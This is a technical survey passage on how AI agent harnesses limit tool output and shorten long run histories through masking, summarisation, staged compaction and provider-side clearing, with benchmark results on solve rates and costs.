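More surprisingly, agents did worse with the one-at-a-time search tool than with no special search tools at all. That tool opened each match in the file viewer and let the agent move on with a *next* command. When there were many matches, agents tended to call *next* until they had looked at every one, which could use up the run's $4 budget or the context window before they had fixed anything.

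The differences are small for a set of 300 tasks. The default and whole-file viewers differ by 16 tasks, and the 100-line and 30-line viewers differ by 11. If the results were independent samples, each difference would have a 95% margin of error of about six points, and only the 6.0-point loss from one-at-a-time search would be distinguishable from zero, barely. Since every setting used the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might be more precise. But every difference in the table is measured from the same 18.0% baseline, so if that score was high by chance, all the differences are inflated.

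The best window size may also depend on the model. Before the main experiments, Yang and colleagues compared 100-line and 200-line windows on 37 other tasks. They tested each size with four combinations of other settings and averaged five attempts for each. GPT-4 Turbo did better with 100 lines in all four combinations, by 1.6 to 4.9 points. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, did better with 100 lines in two combinations and with 200 in the other two, and no gap exceeded 1.6 points.

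### Do agents ask for the next page?

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo paged through search results too much. Petrova and colleagues found the opposite in logs from software that connects coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to services such as issue trackers. No agent ever asked for the second part of a shortened result, although long results were common. For example, results exceeded 8,000 tokens in 37% of calls that listed large planning items and 28% of calls that fetched code changes for review.

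The interface may explain much of the contrast. SWE-agent's tool needed only the word *next* to show more results, while the agents in the logs had to make a new request with a cursor, a value that marks where the next page starts. Petrova and colleagues also counted only explicit requests for more of the same result, so they would have missed agents that ran a narrower search instead. Kumar found that coding agents often did this after a truncation marker. Their finding also comes from a single product, and the two outside teams that shared data did not check it.

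Evaluators cannot assume that a model read past the first page just because the tool offers paging. They have to check the logs to see which pages the model requested.

### Purpose-built tools against a bare shell

SWE-agent's file viewer and search commands were part of a broader argument for designing tools around a model's weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks with the full SWE-agent interface and 11.0% with only a Linux shell.

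Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026. One version of their harness had a shell called *bash* and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The other had only *bash* for working on the code. They tested Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 model on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full tools | SWE-bench Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
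|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the purpose-built tools raised the smallest Nemotron's score by 15.0 points, while the largest scored 3.6 points higher with the shell alone and cost 53% less per task. Both differences were statistically significant. Strong models may still need special tools, since Mistral lost 23.2 points without them on the same benchmark. It ended 32.8% of its shell-only runs without editing any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set.

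The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that the shell-only harness didn't have, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs in that harness ended after such calls. The largest model could combine several operations in one shell command, and it made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified.

These results don't isolate the effect of the viewer window or the search cap, because the comparison also changed the instructions and editing tools and removed the automatic check for errors after each edit. The output cap applied to both versions, so even the shell-only agents did not get unlimited text. Fan and colleagues ran no experiment that varied only the number of lines or matches per call. The SWE-agent test did, but its models are now more than two years old.

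### Limits in web-search tools

Newer experiments on web search come closer to testing the limits themselves. A document search tool has to limit both how many results it returns and how much text it shows from each.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) is a benchmark of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Its standard search tool returns five results and shows the first 512 tokens of each. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one document that contains it. For the rest, the tool can return a document that contains the answer without showing the part where it appears.

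Two models were then tested on the benchmark with an extra tool that opened a whole document. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, while that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, rose only from 10.36% to 11.69%. GPT-4.1 opened an average of 1.85 documents per question and Qwen3-32B only 0.27, so the weaker model rarely read past the point where the text was cut off.

Even a short preview can help an agent decide what to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed a 25-token excerpt from each search result but kept the same number of results in the same order. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points across three document collections. The agent made more model calls without the excerpts, but the extra searching did not recover the lost accuracy.

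Returning more results does not reliably help. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) tested a system that copies search results into a folder, which the agent then explores with shell commands. One model's accuracy was 76% with a limit of 100 documents per search, 75% with 1,000 and 73% with 10,000, while the folder grew from about 1,000 files to about 42,000. The drop is too small to show that more results do harm.

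The search tool in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) retrieves up to 1,000 documents but shows the model excerpts from only the top five. It saves the rest in a list that the agent can page through by rank. The agent can also open a document and page through it by line.

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 74.6% of questions correctly with this system, compared with 58.3% in an earlier one that used the same basic search method and returned five results. Hsu and colleagues also tuned the search method and replaced the limit on steps with a time limit, so we can't attribute the whole gain to paging.

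They also report that searching deeper raised the share of relevant documents retrieved by 25.3%, but that measure includes documents in the saved list that the model never saw. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the searches retrieved 94.1% of the relevant documents, the agent saw excerpts from 58.2%, and it answered 54.8% of questions correctly. With GPT-5.5, the searches retrieved almost the same share, 94.7%, but the agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and answered 83.1% of questions correctly.

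## How do harnesses shorten the history of a long run?

Output caps and viewer windows limit how much text each tool call adds to the history, but the history still grows every turn. To keep a long run inside the context window, a harness has to remove, shorten or rewrite text the model has already read.

An invented run shows what remains of the history under each method. An agent takes 40 turns to repair the program with the wrong database port. The system prompt and task take up 3,000 tokens, and each turn adds 500 tokens of reasoning and action and 1,500 tokens of observation. The full history is therefore 3,000 + 2,000*t* tokens after *t* turns, or 83,000 after turn 40. The evaluator has set a budget of 32,000 tokens.

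Four facts from the run could matter near the end:

- In turn 3, the log shows the port error, and the model writes down both port numbers.
- In turn 12, the model notes that a longer timeout did not help.
- In turn 20, a test fails with an error that appears in about one run in ten. The model doesn't write the error down.
- In turn 33, the test output names three tests that still fail. The model doesn't copy the names.

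### Overflow with no policy

After turn 15, the history has 33,000 tokens and the harness can't send it, so the run ends with an error, as in Fan and colleagues' unprotected runs. The control version in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) also stops when the conversation no longer fits, even if the agent has only half finished its patch.

The example run loses its last 25 turns, and the program's files stay as the last edit left them. The run can still pass, but only if the evaluator tests those files and the agent had already made the right change. Most of Fan and colleagues' unmanaged SWE-bench runs at 32,000 tokens ended while the agent was still looking for the code to change.

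A harness can also recover after a session overflows the context window. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the company's agent software compacts a session when it passes 90% of the window and has a separate recovery step for sessions that overflow anyway. One setting turns off both.

### Masking

Masking has one main parameter, the number *M* of recent observations that stay whole. At the start of turn *t*, Lindenbauer and colleagues replace each observation *o_i* with

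*o′_i* = *p_i* if *i* < *t* − *M*

*o′_i* = *o_i* if *i* ≥ *t* − *M*

where *p_i* is the placeholder. Lindenbauer and colleagues used *M* = 10 in their main experiments.

With SWE-agent's setting of *M* = 5 and 20-token placeholders, the example history at the start of turn 41 has observations 36 to 40 whole and 35 placeholders:

3,000 + 40 × 500 + 35 × 20 + 5 × 1,500 = 31,200 tokens

That just fits, but each further turn adds 520 tokens of reasoning, action and placeholder, so the history exceeds the budget within two more turns. As Lindenbauer and colleagues point out, masking slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it. With *M* = 10, the example would overflow after turn 28. A rule that counts turns doesn't adjust to the window's size, so an evaluator who lowers the token budget may have to lower *M* as well.

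### Graded shortening

Masking treats an observation as either whole or gone. Lewis's rule shortens it in stages:

1. Do nothing until the estimated full prompt reaches half the context window.
2. Keep the newest four tool results whole.
3. Cut every older result to its beginning and end, with a marker in between.
4. Halve the character cap each time the result's age doubles.

A result's age is the number of newer tool results. If the cap started at 4,096 characters per result for ages 4 to 7 (an invented figure), it would be 2,048 for ages 8 to 15, 1,024 for ages 16 to 31 and 512 for ages 32 to 63. Each age group has twice as many results as the one before and half the cap, so each full group takes up at most 16,384 characters. The total text from old observations therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of tool calls, as long as the cap keeps halving. The model's own messages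 still add text every turn because the rule doesn't shorten them.

In one of Lewis's runs, shortening began at turn 60, and one result shrank from 26,684 characters to 512. The harness keeps the complete conversation in memory and builds the shortened view from it before each request, so even a result that is shortened in several stages is cut from the original text each time. The model can't retrieve the original, but it can run the command again.

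### Summarisation

A summarisation policy needs a trigger, a number of recent turns to keep, a summariser model and a prompt. Lindenbauer and colleagues' version counts turns:

1. Wait until *N* + *M* turns have accumulated since the last summary.
2. Give the summariser the previous summary and the oldest *N* of those turns.
3. Replace all of that with the new summary, and keep the last *M* turns whole.

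They set *N* = 21 and *M* = 10, so the first summary comes after turn 31 and covers turns 1 to 21. The example run would overflow long before then, so it needs smaller values. With *N* = 6 and *M* = 5, the harness writes summaries after turns 11, 17, 23, 29 and 35. If each summary has 1,000 tokens, the history after turn 40 contains the system prompt and task, a summary of turns 1 to 30, and the last ten turns in full, which total 24,000 tokens. The history never exceeds 26,000 tokens, however long the run lasts.

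Each new summary replaces the old one, so a fact from turn 3 remains only if all five summaries include it. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the fact, the chance of it remaining after turn 35 would be about 77%.

The summariser is often the agent's own model in a separate call, as in Fan and colleagues' harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0.8 for the agent and zero for the summariser. If the summariser has the same context window as the agent, it needs room for both the old turns and the summary, so the harness has to start summarising before the window gets too full.

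Summarization prompts differ in how much they specify. Fan and colleagues ask for a summary under fixed headings, including the goal, files touched, errors and fixes, pending work and next step, with exact file paths and error messages. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* is looser, covering anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Any instructions a developer supplies replace the whole default prompt, so writing only "focus on preserving code snippets" also removes the request for next steps.

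### Staged policies and recall

A summary costs a model call, while masking costs almost nothing, so a harness can mask first and summarise only if that isn't enough. Fan and colleagues' full policy runs these steps after each turn:

1. Add the new turn to the history. If the model asked for a stored observation, read it back in.
2. Set aside the system prompt and task at the start, and a window of recent turns at the end. Everything else is the middle region.
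3. If the history has reached the soft threshold *B*₁, save each bulky observation in the middle region to a file and leave a placeholder.
4. If the history is still at or above the hard threshold *B*₂, summarise the oldest part of the middle region.

The thresholds *B*₁ and *B*₂ are 60% and 85% of the usable window. The recent window is 30% of it and always includes at least two turns. With a usable window of 32,000 tokens, *B*₁ is 19,200, *B*₂ is 27,200 and the recent window is 9,600, enough for four of the example's turns.

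The example history first passes *B*₁ after turn 9, when it reaches 21,000 tokens. The harness masks observations 1 to 5, reducing it to 13,600. From turn 17 onwards, the harness masks another observation on roughly every turn, but the model's own text keeps accumulating. After turn 36, the history has 27,640 tokens even with the middle region masked, so the harness has to summarise. If it condenses the whole middle region (turns 1 to 32) into 1,000 tokens, the history falls to 12,000. After turn 40, the harness masks observations 33 to 36, and the history ends at 14,080.

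The staged policy needs one summary where plain summarisation needed five, and the summariser reads about 17,000 tokens instead of 64,000. But the harness replaces the observations from turns 1 to 32 with placeholders before the summariser reads those turns. In Fan and colleagues' algorithm, the summariser therefore works mainly from the model's notes and commands, and can't recover a detail that the model never wrote down.

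The recall tool is supposed to cover that loss. Each placeholder shows how many lines and characters were removed and gives an event number that the model can use to fetch the original. While the turn is still in the history, the model can also see which command produced the missing text. Once a summary replaces the turn, the model sees only that it can recall events up to a certain number. Unless the summary mentions what each event contained, the model has to guess which one to fetch.

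Fan and colleagues used the same summary prompt with and without the recall tool, which could have hurt plain summarisation. They told the summariser that the raw events could still be retrieved, so it should not transcribe them. Without the recall tool, a summariser that follows this advice may leave out details that the agent cannot recover.

When a conversation nears the clearing threshold, a model with Anthropic's memory tool gets a warning and can copy important information to files before the text is cleared. This helps only if the model can tell at that point what it will need.

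### What the example run loses

Suppose every summary records the port numbers and the edited files, but leaves out the failed timeout and the rare error.

| After turn 40 | Masking | Summarisation | Staged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the history | 31,200 | 24,000 | 14,080 |
| Port numbers (turn 3) | In the model's notes | In the summary | In the summary |
| Failed timeout (turn 12) | In the model's notes | Lost | Recall only |
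| Rare error (turn 20) | Lost | Lost | Recall only |
| Three failing tests (turn 33) | Lost | Whole | Recall only |

The token counts depend partly on when the run ends. The summarised history falls to 14,000 tokens after each new summary and grows to 26,000 before the next one. The staged history was above 27,000 tokens only four turns before the end.

The agent can also recover some lost details more easily than others. It can get the names of the failing tests back by running the tests once, but would need about ten runs on average to see the rare error again. If its context no longer shows that the timeout fix failed, it may use several turns trying the same fix again. Under plain summarisation, the summariser received the full text of the rare error after turn 29, so a better prompt might have kept it in the summary.

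### Starting afresh

The most drastic method discards every turn. The harness starts a new conversation with the original task, and the agent has to work out from the files what it has already done. Its edits and any notes it saved survive, but it has no record of failed attempts unless it wrote one to a file.

A milder version replaces the earlier turns with a summary, which the harness sends in one message with the next instruction. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* recommends this as the simplest form of compaction. In the example, a restart after turn 36 would leave about 4,000 tokens instead of 12,000. Anthropic says that it trains Claude models on long tasks with this scheme, and that the scheme performs about as well as more elaborate ones for most workloads, but the page gives no measurements.

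A restart can also remove the user's original wording. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes compaction in its software development kit (SDK), a library that runs in the developer's own program. This compaction replaces the entire message history, including the first request, with a summary, so a requirement in that request survives only if the summary includes it. Lindenbauer and colleagues instead keep the original task word for word, as do Fan and colleagues.

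### Why rewriting the history can cost more

Prompt caching covers a request only up to the first changed token, because a model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it. The provider has to process everything from that token on, and charges full price for it.

When a history only grows at the end, the provider processes just the latest turn as new input, but masking also changes an old observation on every turn. At the start of turn 41 in the example with *M* = 5, the harness has just replaced observation 35, so the provider must process the new placeholder and reprocess the five turns after it. The next table uses the earlier prices of $3.00 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, and assumes a window large enough for the full history. It leaves out any extra charge for writing to the cache.

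| Request for turn 41 | Input tokens | New or changed tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 83,000 | 2,000 | 3.0 cents | 24.9 cents |
| Masked, *M* = 5 | 31,200 | 10,020 | 3.6 cents | 9.4 cents |

The masked request has 62% fewer tokens but costs more. In this example, masking doesn't make an individual request cheaper until about turn 54.

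Masking many observations at once, and then leaving the history alone for a while, avoids most of this cost. Suppose the harness clears *c* tokens, and *s* tokens remain after the first change. The clearing has paid for itself after *k* requests if

*k* × *c* × *p*_cache > *s* × (*p*_new − *p*_cache)

where *p*_new and *p*_cache are the prices of new and cached input. At the prices above, this becomes *k* > 9*s*/*c*. If 30,000 tokens remain after the first change, clearing 50,000 tokens pays off after six requests, and clearing 5,000 takes 55. Anthropic's API has a setting for this, *clear_at_least*, which cancels the clearing if it would remove fewer tokens than the developer specifies.

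Summaries also break the cache, but less often than masking on every turn does. The staged policy at first masks in batches, but in the example it loses that advantage after turn 17, because the masked history then stays so close to the soft threshold that almost every new turn crosses it.

### Shortening on the provider's servers

The methods so far run in the harness. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to shorten the history on their own servers.

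Anthropic's tool-result clearing is a form of masking that starts when the prompt passes a set number of tokens, 100,000 by default. It replaces older tool results with placeholders and, by default, keeps the three most recent tool uses whole. A developer can exempt particular tools or also clear the inputs to tool calls, which hides the commands the agent ran. *ClearToolUsesEdit* documents a similar feature in LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, with the same defaults for the trigger and the number of tool uses kept.

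Anthropic also offers server-side summaries, which it calls compaction. Its *Compaction overview* describes two versions. In compaction on demand, which Anthropic recommends, the harness requests a summary and replaces the turns it covers with the returned block. The harness can keep recent turns word for word and continue working while the server writes the summary. In compaction at a token threshold, the API writes the summary during an ordinary request. The threshold is 150,000 tokens by default and can't be set below 50,000, so a developer can't use this version to imitate a 32,000-token budget. The API drops everything before the summary unless the harness pauses and adds some of it back.

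With OpenAI's API, the developer sets a *compact_threshold*. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, when the context crosses it, the server compacts the conversation and returns an item that represents the earlier context. The harness can then drop everything before that item from later requests.

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can hand compaction to the provider or have a model write a summary. The default trigger is 90% of the context window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Inspect's *instructions* setting adds guidance to the prompt, whereas the setting of the same name in Anthropic's API replaces the prompt.

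| Policy | Default or tested trigger | What stays whole | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Every turn | Last 10 observations | Lindenbauer and colleagues |
| Summarisation | 31 turns since the last summary | Last 10 turns | Lindenbauer and colleagues |
| Graded shortening | 50% of the window | Newest 4 tool results | Lewis |
| Staged policy | 60%, then 85% of the usable window | Recent turns, up to 30% of the window | Fan and colleagues |
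| Tool-result clearing | 100,000 tokens | Last 3 tool uses | Anthropic |
| Compaction in the SDK | 100,000 tokens | Nothing | Anthropic |
| Compaction at a threshold | 150,000 tokens | Nothing, unless the harness adds turns back | Anthropic |

A trigger can also fire at the wrong time. Anthropic's SDK adds up all the tokens reported for a request, including those the server read from the cache. If the model searched the web, the server may have made several internal calls and counted the cached text each time. In Anthropic's example, the SDK calculates 334,400 tokens when the conversation may contain only 63,000, so it compacts far too early.

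### What happens to earlier reasoning

Many current models reason at length before they act. Anthropic's API returns this reasoning in thinking blocks, which the harness sends back with the rest of the history. Each block has a signature that lets the API check whether the earlier conversation has changed.

On Claude Fable 5.1, changing any earlier message invalidates every thinking block after it. By default, the API then rejects the request, but the developer can have it remove the invalid blocks and continue. Anthropic says the check prevents people from reusing reasoning the model produced under different instructions.

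Tool results are part of the earlier messages, so if the harness itself masks the first observation, every thinking block from turn 2 onwards fails the check. Masking is supposed to shorten the observations and keep the reasoning, but on this model the harness either gets an error or loses the thinking too, though the visible text and tool calls remain. Anthropic's own clearing and compaction avoid this problem because the API checks the conversation as the harness sent it and edits its copy afterwards. The same masking rule can therefore give the model different inputs depending on whether the harness or the API applies it.

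For Fable 5.1, Anthropic enforces the check by default only for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. The same code could therefore keep running on an older account but stop with an error on a newer one.

Under certain conditions, compaction on demand preserves the thinking in the turns it keeps. With compaction at a threshold, a harness that adds recent turns back has to send them without their thinking. OpenAI says its compaction item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", but doesn't say which parts.

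Anthropic also lets developers clear old thinking separately. With its default settings, this feature, once turned on, keeps the thinking from only the latest assistant turn. A turn here lasts until the next ordinary user message, however many tool calls it includes. An agent that makes 40 tool calls after one request is still in its first turn, so the feature removes nothing. If the harness then adds a reminder such as "you seem to be stuck" as an ordinary user message, a new turn begins and the API clears all the earlier thinking.

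### What an evaluator can inspect

When Anthropic's servers clear tool results, the harness still holds the full history, so a saved trajectory can contain text that the model no longer received. The API's response includes the number of tool uses cleared and tokens removed. Since the API clears the oldest results first, an evaluator who also knows the settings can work out which ones it cleared. The API can also list the position of each removed thinking block and the reason for its removal, but only if the developer has enabled the relevant beta feature.

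Compaction at a threshold returns the summary in its own block, so an evaluator can save it and check whether it kept details such as port numbers. OpenAI encrypts its compaction item and says it isn't meant for people to interpret, so an evaluator can record when compaction happened and how many tokens the model received before and after, but can't check whether the item kept a particular fact.

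Even a complete list of settings can be ambiguous if it leaves out the software version. Inspect's *memory* setting controls whether the model is warned to save important content before compaction. In February 2026, UK AISI's documentation said that "auto" turned the warning off when the provider did the compaction. By May, "auto" turned it on for every compaction method.

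## Is a written summary better than deleting old observations?

The 2024 SWE-agent paper tested whether an agent needs its old observations by running GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 18.0% of the tasks when the harness kept the last five observations and collapsed each older one to a single line, and 15.0% when it kept the full history. That nine-task difference could be due to chance. Deleting the old text did no visible harm, but the paper did not test replacing it with a summary.

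### Three policies on the same 500 tasks

In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summaries by running SWE-agent on all of SWE-bench Verified with each method and with neither, allowing up to 250 turns per run. Masking kept the last ten observations. Each summary covered 21 turns and left the latest ten whole. They tested three models, two of them both with and without thinking, for a total of five configurations.

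| Model | Solved, no policy | Solved, masking | Solved, summaries | Cost per task, no policy | Cost per task, masking | Cost per task, summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
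| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

In the first four rows, no policy changed the solve rate by more than 3.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model, the task-by-task comparison puts the effect of masking between −1.6 and +4.4 points, so a small loss is possible but a large one is unlikely. Both policies cut this model's cost roughly in half.

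Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception. Masking lowered its solve rate by 4.0 points (95% interval −7.8 to −0.2), and summaries lowered it by 9.0 (−13.0 to −5.2). The paper's general claim that both policies save money without significantly reducing success is therefore wrong for one of its five configurations. The five-point gap between masking and summaries is probably not due to chance either, since the other paired intervals on these tasks extend about four points either way.

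The other thinking configuration, Qwen3-32B, doesn't help to explain this. Its runs had a median length of 15 turns, and the harness writes the first summary only after turn 31. Most of these runs therefore ended without a summary, so the 1.8-point difference between "no policy" and "summaries" in that row is probably mostly chance.

### How many observations to keep

Lindenbauer and colleagues chose their settings with GPT-4.1-mini on 150 tasks from the same benchmark. Masking worked best with a window of ten observations and got worse at twenty. Summaries worked better when the harness kept some recent turns whole and summarised more turns than it kept. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between neighbouring values mean little.

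In a second harness, OpenHands, the ten-observation window sharply lowered the solve rate on 50 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Masking matched summaries only with a window of 58. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the cause is how each harness treats failed actions. When an action has a syntax error, SWE-agent removes the retries from the history, while OpenHands keeps them, so ten observations in OpenHands cover less useful work.

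That may be right, but a window of 58 turns is also very long. In SWE-agent, the same model's runs averaged 50 turns without masking or summaries. If its OpenHands runs were about as long, masking removed nothing from many of them, and the match with summaries is weak evidence of how well masking works.

### Do summaries make runs longer?

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, runs averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with no policy. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, runs with summaries were 15% longer than with no policy and 13% longer than with masking. With Qwen3-32B, by contrast, masking lengthened runs by 13%.

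Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. They also tried a summariser that had to criticise the agent's work, including whether the agent was stuck or repeating itself. On 150 tasks, this didn't raise the solve rate and made the runs even longer, apparently because the criticism gave the agent more things to try.

In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale) across 600 published trajectories, while average observation size explained 4%. This is a correlation, and it arises partly because each turn adds to the cost, but it suggests that a policy that shortens each prompt can lose much of its saving if the agent then takes more turns.

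The calls that generate summaries also account for up to 7.2% of the cost of a run. Excluding the cost of these calls, Qwen3-Coder 480B would have cost about $0.60 per task with summaries and $0.61 with masking. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking would still have cost $0.22 with summaries and $0.18 with masking, so the calls explain only part of the difference for that model.

Lindenbauer and colleagues combined the two policies in a hybrid that masks old observations throughout the run and writes a summary only after 53 turns have accumulated. Its summariser reads the original text, whereas the one in Fan and colleagues' staged policy reads mostly placeholders. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, the hybrid cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone. Its solve rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than with no policy, a difference of little more than one task. Summarising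 every 21 turns instead of every 43 made the hybrid less cost-efficient, because masking and summarising both kept invalidating the prompt cache.

### Rewriting one long step at a time

A model can also shorten single steps without writing a running summary. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, describe a system called AgentDiet that does this:

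1. After each step, the harness looks at the step two places back. If that step has 500 tokens or fewer, it leaves it alone.
2. Otherwise a cheaper model rewrites the step. It also sees the step before it and the two after it.
3. The harness uses the new version only if it saves more than 500 tokens.

In one example, a step in which the agent ran a test suite took up 1,995 tokens. The cheaper model reduced it to 259 tokens by replacing the list of passing tests with a short note and keeping the one failing test.

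To choose the rewriting model, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on 100 tasks with five candidate models and several simpler rules. The table shows some of the results, with costs as a share of the unmodified agent's.

| Treatment of long steps | Tasks solved | Agent's own cost | Cost including rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left whole | 65 | 100% | 100% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5 mini | 65 | 70.7% | 78.4% |
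| Rewritten by Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60 | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| 75% of tokens deleted at random | 64 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Deleted entirely | 58 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

In this experiment, rewriting with GPT-5 mini solved seven more tasks than deletion and cost about a fifth more. That is a better comparison than the one Kumar and Pandey use when they cite the experiment as evidence that a learned reducer is hardly better than deletion. They compare 60 tasks at 65.2% of the cost with 58 tasks at 65.5%, but these figures exclude the price of Haiku's own calls, and Haiku had the lowest success of the five rewriting models.

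Even so, this is weak evidence that the rewriting itself preserved success, because a difference of seven tasks out of 100 could be chance, and agents solved 64 with random deletion. Run length is better evidence that deletion hurt. Agents averaged 45.4 steps after deletion and 38.9 with GPT-5 mini, probably because deletion made them look things up again.

Xiao and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that masking must be inferior to rewriting. They treat masking as a variant of their deletion rule, but that rule deleted the agent's own message together with the tool output, after only two steps. Masking keeps the agent's reasoning and commands, and Lindenbauer and colleagues waited ten turns before applying it. The AgentDiet experiments didn't test this form of masking.

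On 200 further tasks from SWE-bench Verified, AgentDiet with GPT-5 mini kept solve rates about the same. Claude 4 Sonnet's solve rate went from 64.5% to 66.5% while its total cost fell by 21%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 50.5% to 52.0% while its total cost fell by 26%.

### The same methods with cheap cached input

*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares masking, summaries and AgentDiet-style rewriting. The tests used three open Qwen models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and gave each model one attempt at each of 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The paper prices the same runs twice, first with cached input at a tenth of the normal input price and then with no discount. The table shows the change in cost relative to an agent that used none of these methods.

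| Policy | Qwen3.6-27B, tenth price | Qwen3.6-27B, no discount | Qwen3-Coder-30B, tenth price | Qwen3-Coder-30B, no discount | Qwen3.8-27B, tenth price | Qwen3.8-27B, no discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Masking every turn, last 10 kept | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
| Masking in batches, when it should pay | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
| Summaries | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
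| Rewriting long steps | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

Masking on every turn was the cheapest policy in four of Lindenbauer and colleagues' five configurations. Here, with the cache discount, it was the most expensive for all three models, because each new placeholder invalidates the cache. In the API price lists that Yang, Dong and colleagues cite, cached input costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal price, so the discounted columns are closer to what a developer pays today.

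The rewriting row is less fair to AgentDiet because the agent's own model did the rewriting, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a model 12 times cheaper than their agent's. If the rewriting model had cost a fifth as much as the agent's, the extra calls would still have left rewriting 6.5–8.1% more expensive than no policy.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile fully. Lindenbauer and colleagues used prices for Qwen3-32B that included no discount for cached input, which they acknowledge inflated its costs. But Gemini's prices did include a discount, and masking still more than halved its cost. The saving also depends on how much of the input the provider serves from the cache, which was 94–98% in Yang, Dong and colleagues' runs.

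In the newer experiment, the only clear effect on solve rate was a 7.8-point drop for Qwen3.8-27B with summaries. Summaries also saved more money on this model than on the other two. They changed the other two models' solve rates by +4.2 and −0.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Masking on every turn changed those two models' rates by −0.5 and +2.0 points. All three models ran with thinking turned off, and the scoring could miss some of an agent's changes, so differences of a few points should be treated with caution.

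Yang, Dong and colleagues also tried replacing old observations with short digests that a fixed rule produces without a model call. On 78 tasks with Qwen3.6-27B, with cached input priced at a tenth of uncached input, using digests cost 17.7% less than batched masking but 2.4% more than keeping the full history.

### When a summary should have the advantage

The fixed size of a summarised history helps only if the run is long enough. Take the invented run from the previous section, with its 2,000 tokens per turn, and apply Lindenbauer and colleagues' settings. The masked prompt at turn *t* has about

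17,280 + 520*t* tokens.

With 1,000-token summaries, the prompt varies between 24,000 and 64,000 tokens and averages 44,000. The masked prompt is therefore shorter than the average summarised prompt until about turn 52, and longer than the largest one from turn 90. Gemini 2.5 Flash's masked runs averaged 44 turns. Most coding runs like these end before the limit on the summarised prompt's size becomes an advantage.

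Coding also suits masking because the files stay on disk and the agent can read them again. Summaries should do better when an agent has to carry many separate findings to the end of a run. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* by putting three BrowseComp-Plus questions into one session. The agent had 60 turns and a window of 32,768 tokens, and it answered all three questions at the end, so it had to keep its first answer while researching the others.

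Qwen3.5-9B answered 45.2% of the questions correctly with summaries and 18.6% with masking. No other experiment here favours summaries by nearly as much.

The limit of 60 turns may have made masking look worse than it would with more turns. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave search agents up to 500 turns, kept the last five observations and let the agents reopen any earlier page. On BrowseComp-Plus, masking raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 62.9% to 74.6%, but the agent made 53.5 more tool calls per question, and a limit of 60 turns for three questions leaves little room for that many extra calls.

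Zhang and colleagues compared masking only with keeping everything, so their results don't show how a summary would have done. They found that the effect of deletion varies with the model and the search tool. The gains were largest when a model of middling accuracy used a good search tool. On GAIA, a set of questions that agents research on the live web, masking lowered the accuracy of the stronger GPT-OSS-120B from 72.8% to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a strong model can already ignore irrelevant text, so masking mainly removes evidence it would have used.

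### Training the summariser

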